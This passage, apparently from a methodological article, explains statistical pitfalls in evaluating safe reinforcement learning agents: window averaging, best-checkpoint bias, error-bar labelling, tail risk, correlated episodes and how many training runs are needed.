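Without correlation the bracket is 1. In training the correlation is usually positive, because consecutive checkpoints are nearly the same network and a bad stretch can last for many updates. Suppose measurements $k$ checkpoints apart have correlation $\rho_k = 0.9^k$. For 50 measurements the bracket is then 15.4, so they are equivalent to only $50/15.4 \approx 3.2$ independent ones. A common shortcut replaces the bracket with $(1+0.9)/(1-0.9) = 19$ and gives 2.6, but it is accurate only for much longer windows. If $s$ is 10, the standard error of the window's mean is 5.6, whereas treating the measurements as independent would give 1.4.

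A long window also includes older agents. If a curve rises by $b$ per epoch, the mean of the last $w$ epochs lies below the end value by

$$\frac{b(w-1)}{2}.$$

If a metric rises by 0.5 per epoch, its average over the last 25 epochs is 6 below its final value. For return, this only understates final performance, but for cost it can hide a violation of the limit. If cost has climbed by 0.5 per epoch to 30, the average is 24 and the run appears to meet a limit of 25.

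The next table combines both errors for a curve that rises by 0.5 per epoch, with one measurement per epoch, $s = 10$ and the same correlation as before. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared gap and the squared standard error.

| Window (epochs) | Gap below the end value | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 25 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
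| 50 | 12.3 | 5.6 | 13.4 |

The best window in the table is only slightly better than the last measurement alone. If the measurements had been independent, the 15-epoch window would have had a total error of 4.3. On a plateau there is no gap, so a longer window is always at least as good, which is why researchers try to establish convergence first. Some methods do not reach a plateau within the budget. When Wagner and colleagues trained their algorithm for 125% longer on a button-pressing task, return and cost were still improving.

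The right window length also depends on what the score should describe. If a developer will deploy the final agent, testing that checkpoint on more episodes is better than averaging in earlier ones. If the score should describe what the method typically produces after about this much training, averaging over a window helps, because the exact update at which training stops is partly arbitrary.

Averaging over a window does not remove the differences between runs. If the long-run averages of separate runs have a standard deviation of 15, and measurements within each run vary around its average with a standard deviation of 10, then a single measurement per run gives run-level scores with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{15^2 + 10^2} \approx 18.0$. A 50-epoch window with the correlation above lowers this only to 16.0, and an infinitely long window would lower it only to 15. Beyond a certain point,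 computing time is better used for additional runs.

### Why the best checkpoint looks too good

Many researchers save checkpoints throughout training, test each one and report the best result. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be one that was lucky. If $m$ checkpoints are equally good, with true score $\mu$ and independent normal test noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score is

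$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \mu + c_m\sigma,$$

where $c_m$ is about 1.54 for 10 checkpoints, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. More frequent testing raises the reported score without improving any agent.

The effect is large when the tests are short. Take 20 checkpoints that each have an accident in one episode out of five, and test each on ten episodes. A given checkpoint gets through all ten without an accident with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

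$$1 - (1 - 0.107)^{20} \approx 0.90.$$

A researcher who reports the best checkpoint will therefore usually report a perfect safety record for an agent that fails 20% of the time.

Checkpoints also differ in quality, so part of the gain can be real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the test noise has a standard deviation of 4. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of 5, and the highest of 20 is about 9.3 points above the average. On average, only $9/25$ of that lead, or 3.4 points, reflects a better agent, and the other 6.0 points disappear in a new test. The real gain is usually smaller than this because neighbouring checkpoints resemble one another.

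Reporting the best checkpoint helps erratic methods most, as it did plain PPO on the household tasks. It can also widen the spread between runs, as it did for data order in the Breakout experiment.

The remedy is to select a checkpoint on one set of episodes and score it on another, so that luck in the selection test doesn't carry over to the score. Yun and colleagues trained eight methods with the same ten seeds. They tested checkpoints on ten episodes at regular intervals, selected one checkpoint per run, and scored it on 1,000 new episodes, or 10,000 per method.

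One of their baselines, which hands control to a recovery policy when an action looks unsafe, shows why the second test matters. On a lane-keeping task, 97.8% of its episodes were safe. At that rate, a ten-episode test has an 80% chance of finding no violations, while about 22 are expected in 1,000 episodes.

The larger test corrects the score, but it can't improve a poor selection. Overall, 64.2% of CPO's lane-keeping episodes were safe, yet in its worst run the selected checkpoint had no safe episodes. Either that run never produced a safer checkpoint or the selection step failed to pick one. The corrected score reflects both the training method and the selection step, so anyone who trains with the method but keeps the last checkpoint may get a different result.

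### Selecting on return when the concern is cost

Researchers often choose the checkpoint with the highest return, even when they will judge it on cost. If risky behaviour earns more reward, this rule favours risky checkpoints. Let $r$ be the correlation across checkpoints between measured return and true cost, and let true cost have mean $\mu_C$ and standard deviation $\sigma_C$. If both follow a joint normal distribution and the checkpoints are independent, the selected one has an expected cost of

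$$\mu_C + r\,\sigma_C\,c_m.$$

If checkpoint costs have a mean of 22, a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.6 with return, the checkpoint with the highest return out of 20 has an expected cost of 27.6. The typical checkpoint meets the limit of 25, but the selected one is likely to exceed it. A fresh test would measure the selected checkpoint's cost correctly, but it would not undo the increase caused by selection. If the correlation is zero, selecting on return leaves the expected cost unchanged, and if it is negative, selection lowers it.

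Yun and colleagues used tasks in which reward and safety conflict directly. In the lane-keeping task, the vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 metres to each side, but the safe lane extended only 1.8 metres. Their new method, which corrects every action to keep the vehicle safe, had a typical sideways error of 0.53 metres and no violations. A baseline with a small penalty for leaving the lane had the same sideways error, but only 1.8% of its episodes were safe. Selecting on sideways error alone would therefore not have distinguished the two methods.

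Selecting on cost alone has the opposite weakness, because it favours agents that hardly move. A common and sensible compromise is to take the checkpoint with the highest return among those whose measured cost is within the limit, but noise can let unsafe checkpoints through. If all 20 checkpoints have a true cost of 27 and the measurements have a standard deviation of 4, about six will appear to meet a limit of 25. Requiring a margin, such as a measured cost at least two standard errors below the limit, makes this much less likely. Researchers should fix the rule in advance, apply it to every method with the same number of checkpoints, and still measure the chosen agent's cost on new episodes.

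### Final score, best score and area under the curve

A fourth kind of score covers all of training. The area under a cost curve is the sum of its values, and dividing that sum by the length of training gives the average cost. For example, a run of 100 epochs, measured without noise, might have a cost of 60 for the first 40 epochs, 10 for the next 50 and 30 for the last 10.

| Score | Cost | Question it answers |
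|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | 30 | How safe is the agent at the end of this budget? |
| Average of epochs 76 to 100 | 18 | How costly is the average agent from late training? |
| Best checkpoint | 10 | How safe an agent can a developer get by testing them all? |
| Average over all epochs | 32 | How costly is the training itself? |

The run meets a limit of 25 on two of these scores and exceeds it on the other two. A developer who plans to keep the last agent needs the final score. The best score is relevant only if the developer will test checkpoints and select one, and the selected checkpoint then needs a fresh test. The late average does not show that 10 of its 25 checkpoints exceed the limit, so researchers should report that share as well.

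The average cost over all epochs matters most when accidents during training do real harm, but it depends on how long training runs. In the example, another 100 epochs at zero cost would halve the average from 32 to 16, while the total cost would stay the same. The total is therefore the better figure to report for harm during training, together with the number of episodes.

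## Measuring the spread between training runs

Papers usually report the average score across runs, followed by a ± sign and a second number. That number may be the standard deviation, which measures how much the runs differ, or the standard error, which measures how precisely the researchers know the average. With five runs, the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error, so a safety claim can depend on which one the paper reports.

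Suppose researchers train five agents with each of two methods, under a cost limit of 25.

| Method | Costs of the five runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 20, 21, 22, 44 | 25.0 |
| B | 23, 24, 24, 25, 26 | 24.4 |

The means are nearly equal, and four of the five runs under each method meet the limit. But A's worst agent exceeds the limit by 19, and B's by only 1.

### Standard deviation and standard error

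The standard deviation measures how far the runs typically lie from their mean $M$:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(S_i - M)^2}.$$

For A, the squared differences are 49, 25, 16, 9 and 361, which add up to 460, so $s = \sqrt{460/4} \approx 10.7$. The run at 44 accounts for 78% of that sum. For B, $s$ is 1.1.

Some researchers divide by $n$ instead of $n-1$, which gives the population standard deviation. Tetteh and Fleming do this and label it, as does *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a study of agents that meet a cost limit on average but not in their worst episodes. For A, the population standard deviation is 9.6. With three runs, it is always 18% smaller than the result from dividing by $n-1$. The difference shrinks as runs are added, so the label matters most in the smallest experiments.

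The standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$, or 4.8 for A and 0.5 for B. It estimates how far the mean would typically move if someone repeated the experiment with five new runs. More runs reduce it but do not make the agents more alike. If A's five runs are representative, 500 runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.5, and roughly 100 of those agents would still have a cost near 44.

### Confidence intervals for the mean

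A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range for the method's true average cost. The usual version uses Student's t-distribution, which allows for the fact that researchers must estimate the standard deviation from few runs:

$$M \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For a 95% interval, $t$ is 4.30 with three runs, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. A's interval is 11.7 to 38.3 and B's is 23.0 to 25.8. Both extend above 25, so neither shows that the method's average cost is below 25. A's worst run (44) and B's worst run (26) lie outside their own method's interval. This can happen because the interval is a range for the average, not for individual agents.

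The t-interval assumes that run-level scores roughly follow a normal distribution, which A's clearly don't. The percentile bootstrap avoids this assumption. The researcher draws five runs at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and records their mean. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the recorded means forms the interval. Five runs allow only 3,125 ordered draws, so the researcher can use all of them to calculate the exact interval, which is 19.2 to 34.8 for A.

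This interval is much narrower than the t-interval, but not necessarily more accurate. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested the bootstrap on 200 runs of an algorithm that plays Atari games. They repeatedly picked a few runs, built an interval from them and checked whether it contained the score from all 200. With three runs, the intervals were too narrow and missed that score more than 5% of the time.

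No interval can reflect a kind of failure that never occurred in the sample. When Patterson and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, about 5% of the agents performed very badly. The probability that ten runs include no such agent is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. In their example, all ten runs went well, and four of the intervals they calculated, including the t-interval and the bootstrap, were too optimistic and missed the true mean. A more cautious interval contained it but covered most of the possible range.

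### Error bars without labels

Suppose a paper reports A's cost as 25.0 ± 4.8 without saying that 4.8 is the standard error. A reader who takes it for the standard deviation will expect most agents to lie between 20 and 30 and won't suspect that one has a cost of 44. A reader who takes it for the half-width of a 95% confidence interval will think the mean is known to within 4.8, when the correct half-width is 13.3. Even with normally distributed scores, the range within one standard error of the sample mean contains the true mean in only about 63% of five-run experiments.

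The shaded band around a learning curve has the same problem. Researchers who prefer a tidy plot have a reason to choose the standard error, which gives the narrowest of the usual bands. The caption should name the statistic and give the number of runs so that readers can convert it to another statistic.

### Ranges of trained agents

Even a correctly labelled standard deviation can hide failed runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two common algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the results showed no significant departure from a normal distribution in a standard test. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed with returns near zero, which fell outside one standard deviation of the mean.

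In a simplified case where 30% of runs score 0 and 70% score 100, the mean is 70 and the standard deviation is about 46, so a range of one standard deviation either side of the mean starts at about 24 and excludes the failed runs. With two outcomes like these, the range excludes the failures whenever fewer than half the runs fail.

Tanaka and Mahmood instead recommend the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, divided by the range of possible scores so that tasks can be compared. They also plot the individual learning curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Patterson and colleagues plotted the curve of their median agent, which fluctuated considerably more than the mean curve.

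Percentiles work well with 100 runs. With only five, software has to interpolate, and the usual method puts A's 95th percentile at 39.6. No agent had that cost, and the highest was 44. A plot of all five points takes no more space and includes the highest cost.

A tolerance interval is a range that contains at least a stated share (such as 90%) of all the agents a method would produce, with a stated confidence (such as 95%). Patterson and colleagues recommend it and demonstrate it with 50 runs. If nothing is assumed about the distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest of five runs contains at least 90% of future agents with only 8% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence takes 46 runs.

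Five runs are enough to calculate a tolerance interval if we assume a normal distribution. The interval extends about 4.3 standard deviations either side of the mean. B's interval reaches 29.3, so even these five similar agents are weak evidence that nearly all of B's future agents would meet the limit. Tanaka and Mahmood object that tolerance intervals add complexity that a description of spread may not need. Their objection is reasonable for a description based on 100 runs, but a safety claim usually covers agents that nobody has trained yet.

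| Summary | A | B | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10.7 | 1.1 | Typical distance of a run from the mean |
| Standard error | 4.8 | 0.5 | Uncertainty of the mean |
| 95% t-interval | 11.7 to 38.3 | 23.0 to 25.8 | Plausible values of the true mean |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 19.2 to 34.8 | 23.6 to 25.4 | The same, without assuming normality |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 18.4 to 39.6 | 23.2 to 25.8 | Middle 90% of the observed runs |
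| Normal tolerance interval | −21 to 71 | 19.5 to 29.3 | At least 90% of future agents, with 95% confidence |
| Lowest to highest | 18 to 44 | 23 to 26 | Every observed run |

The negative end of A's tolerance interval is impossible for a cost, another sign that the normal assumption doesn't fit.

### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues addressed a different problem, which is how to summarize an algorithm's results across many games. Researchers often test an algorithm on dozens of games, with three to ten runs per game, and publish one overall score. The mean can depend mostly on a few games with very high scores, and the median can stay the same even if the algorithm scores zero on nearly half the games.

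To see how reliable such scores are, they trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and repeatedly sampled small sets of those runs. The medians varied so much that reasonably precise estimates needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers thought sufficient. The median was also biased. For one algorithm, increasing the number of runs from 5 to 100 shifted the expected median by about 36% of that algorithm's average improvement over another algorithm.

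They recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For $N$ scores in ascending order $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(N)}$, with $k = \lfloor N/4 \rfloor$,

$$\mathrm{IQM} = \frac{1}{N-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{N-k} x_{(j)}.$$

Its confidence intervals were much narrower than the median's. Agarwal and colleagues calculated them with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each game, keeping the number of runs per game the same, and then recalculates the overall score. For a single task, this is the ordinary bootstrap.

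With five runs, $k$ is 1, so A's interquartile mean leaves out the unsafe run and averages 20, 21 and 22, which gives 21. B's is 24.3. A is clearly safer by this measure, although B is slightly safer by the ordinary mean.

The usual argument for trimming assumes that high scores are good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified Atari games, uses the interquartile mean because a few runs with unusually high scores can make an algorithm look better than it typically is. Dropping those runs makes a claim about return more cautious, but dropping runs with unusually high cost makes a claim about cost less cautious, because those runs produced the dangerous agents.

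Some safety researchers leave out the best and worst runs when they report results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a study of agents that exploit flaws in their reward, has nine runs per method and drops the two best and the two worst. The stated reason is that the returns are heavy-tailed or split into two groups in several settings. But if the lower group consists of agents that still exploit the flaw, two such agents in nine runs would not affect the reported figure, however badly they behaved.

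A confidence interval around the interquartile mean sometimes reflects an extreme run that the point estimate excludes. For A, the 95% bootstrap interval is 18.7 to 36.7, because some of the draws include the run at 44 several times. In larger experiments, the interval can miss extreme runs too. If two of 20 runs end at 44, a draw must include them at least six times in total before any reaches the middle half. That happens in about 1.1% of draws, too few to affect the upper end of the interval, even though a tenth of the agents are dangerous.

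Patterson and colleagues criticise the interquartile mean for ignoring failed agents, but they also report its authors' defence that it was meant mainly for collections of tasks, where trivial or nearly impossible games can distort the average. The measure summarises typical performance, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend also showing the whole distribution in a performance profile, which plots the share of runs scoring above each possible value. A profile of costs would show that a fifth of A's runs are above 30 and none of B's are.

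The defence is fair for return, but pooling tasks doesn't make the interquartile mean suitable for cost. With eight tasks and five runs each, it discards the ten highest scores. A method could fail in every run of two tasks, and the interquartile mean would be the same whether those ten costs were slightly or vastly above the rest.

*SafeExplorer* (2026), a study of agents that hand over to a recovery policy when they are in danger, reports interquartile means of reward and total falls over ten runs. It also gives results for individual runs, which show the extremes that the interquartile mean leaves out. For the number of falls before an agent learns the task, it averages over the successful runs and states how many of the ten succeeded. Anyone who uses the interquartile mean for a safety measure should at least report the worst run beside it.

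### Dispersion and tail risk

Chan and colleagues measure the width of a distribution separately from its bad end. For width, or dispersion, they use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For the bad end they use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. For return, the worst outcomes are the lowest, and for cost they are the highest:

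$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[C \mid C \ge q_{1-\alpha}(C)\bigr],$$

where $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the cost that a share $\alpha$ of outcomes reach or exceed.

The example shows why both measures are necessary. The interquartile range is 2 for A (from 20 to 22) and 1 for B, so both methods look consistent by that measure. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the worst fifth of five runs is a single run, so CVaR is that run's value, which is 44 for A and 26 for B.

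CVaR notation varies, so a paper should specify which tail it reports. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which recommends tail measures for safety-critical tasks, labels CVaR by the percentile where the tail begins. Its 0.95 therefore refers to the same tail as 0.05 in the formula above.

Chan and colleagues apply both kinds of measure across time, runs and episodes.

| Variation | Dispersion | Tail risk |
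|---|---|---|
| Across time within a run | Interquartile range of the changes between evaluations, in a sliding window | CVaR of sudden drops, and of drops below the best score so far |
| Across runs | Interquartile range across smoothed learning curves | CVaR of final scores |
| Across episodes of a frozen agent | Interquartile range of episode scores | CVaR of episode scores |

Taking changes between evaluations removes the general upward trend, so the measure doesn't count steady learning as instability. The drop below the best score so far shows a slow decline that no single step would reveal. For cost, the equivalent is the rise above the lowest cost so far. If a run's cost goes from 60 to 30, 12, 18 and 40, the largest single increase is 22, but the rise above the lowest cost is 28.

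These measures can conflict. Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms for simulated robots, with 30 runs per task. Two of them, SAC and TD3, had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. After training, both were relatively unreliable across episodes, despite having the best median scores.

Researchers still use the scheme. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) measures dispersion across time and across runs for agents that defend computer networks, and calculates CVaR over repeated tests of each trained agent. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tests five standard algorithms that constrain average cost to 25, running each final agent for 100 episodes and averaging the worst ten. It found tail costs above the limit on three navigation tasks.

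CVaR over episodes and CVaR over runs can give very different results. Suppose ten agents trained with method C each have a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten and no cost otherwise. With method D, nine agents never have any cost, and the tenth has a cost of 200 in every episode. The two methods look identical when the episodes are pooled, with a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 200. But the worst tenth of runs has a mean cost of 20 for C and 200 for D. A few test episodes would identify D's bad agent, while all of C's agents are somewhat dangerous.

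### Why episodes are not independent

Episodes from one run share a trained network, so an agent that has learned a bad habit tends to repeat it. Let each measurement be

$$X_{ik} = \mu + u_i + e_{ik},$$

where $\mu$ is the method's average, $u_i$ is the amount by which run $i$ differs from it, and $e_{ik}$ is the variation of episode $k$ within that run. If $u_i$ has variance $\sigma_b^2$ and $e_{ik}$ has variance $\sigma_w^2$, the correlation between two episodes of the same run is

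$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

For method D, $r$ is 1, since one episode reveals everything about the agent. For method C it is about 0.

With $n$ runs of $m$ episodes each, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm} = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{nm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)r\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is the ratio of the variance to what it would be if all $nm$ episodes were independent. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent episodes. For 5 runs of 200 episodes with $r = 0.2$, the design effect is $1 + 199 \times 0.2 = 40.8$. The 1,000 episodes therefore give as much information as about 25 independent ones, and a standard error calculated as if they were all independent is too small by a factor of 6.4.

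The equivalent number can never exceed $n/r$, which is 25 here, however long researchers test each agent. Ten runs of 100 episodes use the same number of test episodes but give an equivalent number of about 48. The multiplier for a t-interval is still 2.78, not the value for 25 separate observations, because only five runs provide information about the variation between runs.

### Analysing runs and episodes together

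The simplest correct analysis averages the episodes within each run and treats the $n$ averages as the data. The two intervals for A and B use this method. It gives every run equal weight, whereas pooling gives more weight to runs with more episodes. For example, if researchers test each agent for a fixed number of steps and an accident ends an episode, agents that have more accidents produce more episodes and count for more in the pooled rate.

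A hierarchical bootstrap resamples runs, then resamples episodes within each chosen run. It suits statistics that need individual episodes, such as a pooled CVaR. For a plain mean, it makes the interval slightly too wide because the differences between run averages already include the noise from testing. Tetteh and Fleming avoid this by resampling only the runs when they compare rates.

A mixed model fits the equation for $X_{ik}$ directly and estimates $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_w$ from the data. It can handle unequal numbers of episodes, and can include a term for each test scenario if every agent faces the same scenarios. For outcomes such as collision or no collision, a logistic version models the probability instead. With five runs, however, the estimate of $\sigma_b$ is very rough and sometimes exactly zero, in which case an ordinary fit treats all the episodes as independent. Averaging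 by run is usually safer with so few runs.

### Two results from one driving study

Tetteh and Fleming's experiments show how much the unit of analysis can matter. Their new method uses a vision-and-language model to score pictures of the scene and rewards the agent when the scene looks safe. In one simulated task, a car must reach a goal while avoiding puddles and a moving box. They trained six agents with the new method and six with a baseline, then tested each agent on 200 episodes. The pooled catastrophe rate, which is the share of all episodes with a cost above 100, was 13.2% for the baseline and 12.7% for the new method.

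The new method had the lower rate in four of the six pairs of runs with matching seeds and training lengths. This is weak evidence, because six tosses of a fair coin give at least four heads 34% of the time. The run-level bootstrap interval for the difference is −3.1 to +1.9 percentage points, so the data are consistent with either a modest improvement or a small deterioration. Three of each method's six runs trained for twice as long as the other three, so the six runs do not all repeat the same procedure.

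In this task, treating the 1,200 episodes per method as independent gives almost the same interval, −3.2 to +2.2, because the runs' rates varied only about as much as they would if identical agents were each tested on 200 episodes. The estimated design effect is close to 1.

In the hardest traffic setting, the ten runs per method differed far more. The baseline's catastrophe rates ranged from 14% to 60%, and the new method's from 6% to 40%. These rates imply design effects of roughly 3.8 and 2.8, so the 500 episodes per method provide about as much information as 130 and 180 independent ones. These are rough estimates, partly because all the agents drove the same 50 scenarios. Treating the episodes as independent would give an interval of −17.5 to −6.9 for the 12.2-point fall in the catastrophe rate. Tetteh and Fleming's run-level interval is −21.8 to −3.2, which still excludes zero but includes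 much smaller benefits.

In the easiest setting, which had only three runs per method, the new method's catastrophe rate was 18.7 points higher. The run-level bootstrap interval, +5.3 to +35.3, excludes zero. But bootstrap intervals from three runs tend to be too narrow, and a t-interval calculated from the same six rates is about −16 to +53, which includes zero. Tetteh and Fleming call this an important adverse result but say that three runs are too few to establish it.

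## How many training runs are enough

With five runs, the interval for method A's average cost was 11.7 to 38.3, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method met its limit of 25. More runs would narrow the interval, but each one requires training the method from start to finish. The number needed depends on the claim. Estimating one method's average usually takes fewer runs than showing that it outperforms another, and ranking many methods can take far more.

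### Run counts in recent papers

Seven papers from 2024 to 2026 illustrate current practice. All of them train simulated agents that must avoid hazards or respect a cost limit. The papers are not a random sample, so they can't show what is typical of the field.

Two of the seven, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024), used three runs per method. The first tested each agent on 20 episodes. The second compared algorithms by how long their agents stayed in unsafe states without a break during training. Wagner and colleagues used five runs. Tetteh and Fleming used three, six or ten, depending on the task. Yun and colleagues, Tomilin and colleagues, and *SafeExplorer* used ten.

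In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) made a more systematic count for reinforcement learning in general, using deep reinforcement learning papers from ICML 2022, a large conference. Of the 18 papers that used a standard set of simulated robot tasks, 11 did three to five training runs and only three did more than ten.

With only three runs, a safety result can depend on a single agent. In one task of *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated ball must circle inside a safe area, and the cost limit is again 1. An existing method, CCAC, has a cost of 10.19 ± 17.65. Since $10.19 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 17.65$, the bound used earlier for the drone costs shows that two agents had almost no cost and the third had about 30.6. If a third of all CCAC agents fail like this, three new runs would include no failure about 30% of the time, and the method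 would appear safe.

### Power analysis step by step

Power analysis is the standard way to choose the number of runs before an experiment. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains it for reinforcement learning. The researcher fixes three quantities and uses them to calculate the number of runs per method, $n$.

The first quantity is the effect size, which is the difference the experiment should be able to detect. It is convenient to measure it in standard deviations across runs:

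$$\theta = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the true averages of the two methods and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, assumed equal. If run-level costs have a standard deviation of 10 and a reduction of 8 would matter, $\theta$ is 0.8.

The second quantity is the false positive rate, usually 5%. With normally distributed scores and a two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. The third quantity is power, the probability of detecting a true difference, usually 80%. To reach that power, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold.

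The standard error of a difference between two averages of $n$ runs is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The true difference $\theta\sigma$ must therefore equal $(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, which gives

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\theta^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{\theta^2}.$$

For a difference of 0.8 standard deviations this is 24.5 runs, and for 1.0 it is 15.7. Estimating $\sigma$ from the same runs raises the threshold slightly and adds about one run, so the researcher needs 26 and 17 runs per method, respectively. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs.

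Colas and colleagues do the calculation in the other direction. For a given $n$, they compute the chance $\beta$ of missing a true difference $\epsilon$ between methods whose standard deviations are $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$\beta = F\!\left(t_\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/n}}\right).$$

Here $t_\alpha$ is the significance threshold and $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the t-distribution. The researcher raises $n$ until $\beta$ falls to 0.2, which gives a power ($1 - \beta$) of 0.8.

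These numbers apply to averages. If the outcome is whether a trained agent stays within its cost limit, each run gives only a yes or no, and the experiment usually needs more runs. Suppose 20% of a baseline's agents exceed the limit and a new method reduces that to 5%. Detecting the improvement with 80% power takes about 76 runs of each method, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. None of the seven papers used anywhere near that many runs.

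### A pilot with five runs

Colas and colleagues demonstrate the procedure with two variants of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, on the simulated running robot HalfCheetah. One variant explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and the other by adding noise to its network. In a pilot with five runs each, the average returns were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.1, so the 39% difference was not significant.

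They calculated that five runs would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time, and ten runs would miss it 19% of the time. With ten runs, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, a significant difference. The reported p-value is 0.0037, although the printed averages and standard deviations give about 0.011. Both values are well below 0.05, so someone who had stopped at five runs and concluded that the variants performed alike would probably have been wrong.

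The pilot calculation is somewhat optimistic because its miss rates correspond to a one-sided threshold, which is easier to pass, while the pilot's p-value is two-sided. With a two-sided threshold, the same formula gives miss rates of about 68% for five runs and 31% for ten, and reaching 80% power takes 13 runs.

Using the pilot's difference as the effect size is also risky. That difference was 1,382 with a standard error of about 745, so the true value could easily be half as large, and 13 runs would then be far too few. It is safer to start from the smallest difference that would matter in practice and use the pilot only to estimate the spread.

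With few runs, a comparison can also show a difference that doesn't exist. In another example, Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah, both from the same implementation of DDPG with the same settings. The p-value was 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference also excluded zero.

### How poorly few runs estimate the spread

Power analysis needs a value for $\sigma$, and a small pilot provides a bad one. For normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

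$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad \text{to} \quad s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}},$$

where the two denominators are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. With three runs, it reaches from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. If three agents have costs with a standard deviation of 4, the method's true standard deviation could plausibly be 2 or 25.

| Runs per method | 95% interval for the standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Smallest difference detected with 80% power, in standard deviations |
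|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.9 |

The error often leads to experiments that are too small. An estimate of the spread from five runs is about 6% too low on average, but Colas and colleagues consider a case, not an unusual one, where it is 40% too low. A researcher who wants to detect a difference of 0.9 standard deviations would then plan seven runs per method, while the same calculation with the correct spread gives 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

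Twenty pilot runs is a lot in a field where entire experiments often have three to ten. A safeguard that needs fewer runs is to repeat the calculation with a larger standard deviation. With five pilot runs, for example, researchers could double the estimated standard deviation and check whether the planned experiment would still detect anything useful.

The drone costs from *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* are a rare published check of a three-run result. With six runs, the average barely changed, but the standard deviation was little more than half as large as with three, even though small samples more often understate the spread. Both experiments are too small to show which standard deviation is closer to the true value.

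### The CRAX measurements

For their CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues measured how uncertainty falls as runs are added. They trained eight baselines, seven of them designed for safety, 20 times on each of the eight tasks at the easiest level, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each. This was feasible because CRAX runs the simulation on a graphics processor. One run of the ordinary PPO algorithm on a robot-arm task takes 13 minutes. They estimate that their main evaluation, which took two weeks, would have taken close to a year on the older Safety-Gymnasium.

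They divided the half-width of each final score's 95% confidence interval by the average score, then averaged this percentage over the baselines and over reward and cost. Across the tasks, the result was about 90% with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Adding more runs reduced it only slightly. They chose ten runs for the rest of the study.

Tomilin and colleagues don't state which formula they used for the intervals, but it may be possible to infer it from the reported percentages. A t-based interval has a half-width of 8.98 standard deviations with two runs, 2.48 with three and 1.24 with five. Dividing the percentages by these values gives the implied spread between runs. The last column does the same for a simpler interval that uses 1.96 whatever the number of runs.

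| Runs | Reported half-width, as a share of the average | Half-width of a t-interval, in standard deviations | Implied spread with t-intervals | Implied spread with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 8.98 | 10% | 65% |
| 3 | 40% | 2.48 | 16% | 35% |
| 5 | 22% | 1.24 | 18% | 25% |

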